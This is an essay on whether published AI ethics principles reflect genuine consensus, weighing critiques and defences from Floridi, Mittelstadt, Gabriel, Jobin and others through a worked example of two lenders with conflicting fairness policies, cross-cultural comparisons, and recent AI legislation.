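Floridi and Cowls call the overlap among the six documents "impressive and reassuring". But they almost immediately reject the idea that shared words show shared meaning, warning that the convergence "demands caution" and that people often use similar terms to mean different things. They also don't claim that the drafters speak for everyone. They describe the documents as "expert-driven" and want more cultures to contribute. They say only that the principles can serve as an "architecture" within which others develop laws, standards and practices. Readers who cite the article as proof of worldwide agreement are attributing claims to Floridi and Cowls that they left out or denied.

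Floridi was bolder in *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019), which described an "emerging consensus" about what ethical machine learning should be. The coauthors thought it now reached beyond the West, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by China's science ministry, had just released 15 principles that closely resembled the five. Yet they called the consensus "fragile" and explained why in a footnote that concedes much of what the critics argue. The sets of principles have gaps, and their wording varies too much to guarantee that the drafters meant exactly the same thing. The principles also have no legal force, so a country or company can drop them for a more convenient set.

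### One word, several commitments

The best-known objection is that people can endorse the same principle but mean different things by it. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that fairness and dignity are what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. People interpret these concepts through their political and philosophical beliefs, and can rationally and sincerely hold conflicting interpretations. The conflict often stays hidden until someone tries to put the principle into practice. Mittelstadt therefore warns against mistaking a "high-level compromise" for consensus.

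Jobin and colleagues found such differences throughout the 84 documents they reviewed. Under justice, some drafters wanted to remove bias from data, some wanted a right to appeal against decisions, and others wanted fair access to the benefits of AI. Public bodies stressed the effect on jobs. Companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or unwanted bias. Under responsibility, different drafters held developers, designers or whole industries responsible for AI, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is.

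Many of these demands are compatible, since one organisation can want both unbiased data and a right of appeal. Others conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of collecting larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

Two demands can also conflict within a single principle. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 600 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. Two lenders can predict perfectly who will repay. The "accurate lender" approves exactly those people. The "equal lender" approves 450 people in each group, giving priority to those who would repay.

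| | Accurate lender | Equal lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in group A | 60% | 45% |
| Approval rate in group B | 30% | 45% |
| People refused who would repay | 0 | 150, all in group A |
| People approved who would default | 0 | 150, all in group B |

Both lenders can claim to honour justice. The accurate lender treats people who are equally likely to repay in the same way, whichever group they belong to. The equal lender gives each group the same share of the loans, which may seem fairer if past discrimination is why fewer people in group B can repay. Floridi and Cowls's principle of justice covers both avoiding unfairness and sharing prosperity, so both policies fit under it.

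Better technology would not end this dispute, because both lenders already predict perfectly. Nor would a different quota, because the equal lender makes 300 mistakes at any equal approval rate from 30% to 60%, and more outside that range. Changing the rate within the range only changes who bears the mistakes. At 30%, the lender refuses 300 people in group A who would have repaid, and at 60% it lends to 300 people in group B who will default.

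The other principles don't settle the matter. Both lenders could satisfy explicability by publishing their rules and naming a manager responsible for them. Non-maleficence counts against lending to people who will default, since debt can ruin them, but it also counts against refusing people who need the money and would repay.

### Leaving the details to rules

Defenders of principles can reply that nobody expected a principle to choose between the two lenders. Principlism leaves that choice to specification, and Beauchamp and Childress accepted that some conflict would remain. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), again including Floridi, answered Mittelstadt directly in *Ethics as a service* by comparing ethical principles to a constitution. They wrote that it would be a mistake to criticise a country's constitution for being of no direct use in regulating medical appliances, because that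 is what legislation is for. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) makes a similar reply to Luke Munn, who had called AI principles meaningless. On this view, critics are wrong to expect principles to give the precise instructions that rules provide.

The comparison with constitutions is a good answer to the charge that principles are useless, but it gives less support to the claim that people agree on them. Many constitutions have courts that can decide what "equality" requires and bind the losing side, so people who accept such a constitution have agreed on a way to settle disputes, even if they disagree about what it means. Two lenders who endorse justice have no such procedure. Morley and colleagues themselves acknowledge that sometimes "there is no social consensus" about the right interpretation of a principle, and that the answer depends on whose views someone collects.

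Their own example shows how much an interpretation can differ from the original principle. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups, based an ethics framework on the five principles, and Floridi chaired its ethics board. In the framework, autonomy becomes "Be open and understandable in communications", which most readers would expect under explicability. Explicability becomes "Be worthy of trust", although trust had no clear place among the five. A start-up could find this advice useful and still get a different idea of autonomy from the one Floridi and Cowls described.

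### Agreeing for different reasons

Political philosophy offers a stronger defence of consensus. John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on shared principles among people who accept them for different reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers whether the idea could apply to AI, with human rights as the model. Some people support human rights because they believe human life is sacred, others see them as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others think they promote welfare. All three groups can oppose state violence without agreeing on which theory is right.

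This defence shows that one kind of divergence Jobin and colleagues reported, over why the principles matter, is compatible with agreement. Two drafters can both want transparency, one to build trust and the other for legal reasons. But Gabriel thinks it is a problem when people disagree about what a principle means, whom it covers or how to implement it. For example, some people apply fairness only to the way a system makes decisions, while others also apply it to who gains and who loses. The two lenders have this kind of disagreement, since they would give different answers to 300 of the 2,000 applicants.

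Gabriel, following Rawls, also expects people in an overlapping consensus to keep endorsing the principles after seeing them in practice. A person in group A might stop supporting "justice in lending" when the equal lender refuses a loan that this person would have repaid. The guidelines have mostly not been tested in this way, and Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus "may be premature".

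### Whose agreement it is

Gabriel also doubts that the guidelines represent the people AI affects, because companies wrote the largest share of them. In the collection of 84, however, companies led government agencies by only one document, and if company alliances are counted with companies and intergovernmental bodies with government agencies, the public side leads by 26 to 23. Gabriel's doubt is better supported by the 24 documents that Jobin and colleagues found were addressed only to people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its members or employees. Such a document may contain sensible rules for a company's engineers, but it is weak evidence of what the company's customers think.

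*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) treats this as a problem of legitimacy. The drafters rarely talk to one another, almost all of them work in the Global North, and no institution sorts through what they produce. Yilma compares them with the campaigners who wrote "bills of rights" for the internet. Many such documents appeared after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, and interest then faded. Yilma warns that without a more settled process, companies will be free to define fairness and justice to suit their own interests. A bank that prefers the accurate lender's policy because it avoids bad debts could call that policy fair, and no one would have the authority to correct it.

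#### China and the European Union

Morley, Floridi and colleagues relied on the Beijing principles to show that agreement had spread. A closer comparison of another Chinese document points the other way. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, set the eight principles of a Chinese national committee on AI governance beside the seven requirements of the HLEG. Both lists include fairness, privacy and safety, but the details differ:

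- *Fairness.* The European text is about protecting people from discrimination over such things as gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese text urges developers to upgrade "all industries", reduce regional disparities and prevent data monopolies.
- *Privacy.* Europeans expect protection from both companies and the state. According to Fung and Etienne, the Chinese guidelines restrict companies and malicious actors, while the state keeps full access to personal data.

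The difference over privacy is more serious than the one over fairness, because a government that reads its citizens' messages could comply with the Chinese privacy principle while violating the European one. The difference over fairness is partly one of emphasis, since the Chinese committee also asks developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible".

Fung and Etienne trace these differences to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. That explanation is less certain than the comparison, because they note that the Japanese, who share much of the same heritage, have little trust in their government. A national committee's text is also better evidence of official policy than of what ordinary people in China want.

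#### Fourteen experts and 829 users

Interviews can show more directly how people understand the principles. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts from 10 countries, including Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and Zambia, to define five common values in their own cultural context. The experts did not reject these familiar values, but they often gave them another meaning. They described privacy as something that families and communities negotiate together. They said fairness depended on whether people could access AI at all, given the cost of devices and the lack of electricity or internet. They understood transparency as having grounds for trust. One participant described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain. Nobody could explain, and the farmers became uneasy about sharing their data.

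The study can show that such interpretations exist, but not how common they are. Oguine and colleagues approached 62 people and interviewed 14, with only one person from most of the countries. They say their findings are not meant to be generalised. They also asked for definitions based on culture, which invited participants to look for cultural differences. With one expert from France and one from the United States, the interviews cannot establish that Europeans or Americans would answer differently. Many people in rich countries also think a service is unfair if the poor can't use it.

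A larger study partly supports the guidelines. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the 11 principles from Jobin and colleagues' survey on 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between versions of a product and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Participants generally gave priority to privacy, justice and transparency, and cared least about sustainability and solidarity. The last two were also among the rarest principles in the 84 documents, so the drafters' priorities overlapped somewhat with the public's.

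The priorities nevertheless varied between countries and between medical, financial and educational uses. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they are leaving the matter to regulators. The experiment also measured what people want from products they might use. A loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's software, and may care about different things from the bank that bought it.

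### Why medicine could use its principles

Even a sincere agreement among everyone affected would need a way to influence decisions. Mittelstadt argues that the four principles worked in medicine because the profession already had four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, while developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. Nazi experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to American rules on research in the 1970s. AI developers come from many fields and may never meet the people their systems harm.

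Third, medicine has tested methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and reviews of difficult cases. Finally, patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can end the doctor's career. The main associations for computing professionals can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working without belonging to one.

Mittelstadt grants that doctors have behaved badly under these institutions and that hospitals also face financial pressure, so the difference between medicine and AI is one of degree. It also varies within AI, because a developer who sells a diagnostic system to a hospital has to deal with medical regulators, while one who builds a system for ranking job applicants may have no equivalent regulator.

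The argument about methods also implies that a principle's popularity can't justify a rule derived from it, because other people could derive a different rule from the same principle. Mittelstadt concludes that each step from principle to practice needs its own justification. The equal lender can't defend a 45% approval rate by citing the 68 of 84 guidelines that endorse justice, since the accurate lender could cite the same guidelines.

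Floridi and his co-authors have looked for ways to put the principles into practice. In 2019, Morley and colleagues collected tools that developers could use to apply each of the five principles, and found most of them hard to use. In 2021, Morley and colleagues judged almost all such tools either so flexible that a company could pick whichever suited it, or too strict to allow for real disagreement. Many could show that a dataset was biased but did not help developers decide what to do about it. The researchers still thought the effort worthwhile, because medical and research ethics had shown that people can apply abstract principles.

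Other defenders of principles emphasise their effect on professional culture. Medicine once assumed that "doctor knows best". Teaching doctors to respect autonomy changed how they thought about patients, and a doctor who believes in informed consent will take more care over it than one who only wants a signature. Principles such as fairness could similarly change a technology industry that mainly values speed and scale. People who already share a rule's purpose are also more likely to follow it.

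The evidence that Mittelstadt cites makes the cultural defence plausible only under certain conditions. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes in various workplaces found that merely having a code had no discernible effect, but that codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. The cultural defence also doesn't depend on consensus, because developers' disagreement about what fairness means can lead to useful argument.

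### What the law has changed

Mittelstadt thought in 2019 that stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term, but AI development now differs less from medicine in this respect. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Developers can be fined for breaking these laws, but not for breaking voluntary principles.

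None of the three laws makes AI development a licensed profession or gives developers a duty, like a doctor's, to put the affected person first. Mittelstadt said the principles-based approach could count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. By that standard it has not yet succeeded, although the European guidelines preceded the AI Act.

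The laws also specify some principles in much more detail than others. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about preventing catastrophic harm from powerful models, so they give non-maleficence a definite meaning but would not affect either lender. The AI Act does cover lending. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires its providers to look for bias in their data, but it doesn't specify whether fairness means equal approval rates or accurate predictions. Regulators and courts may eventually have to decide, and both lenders would have to follow their decision, though it wouldn't persuade either of them.
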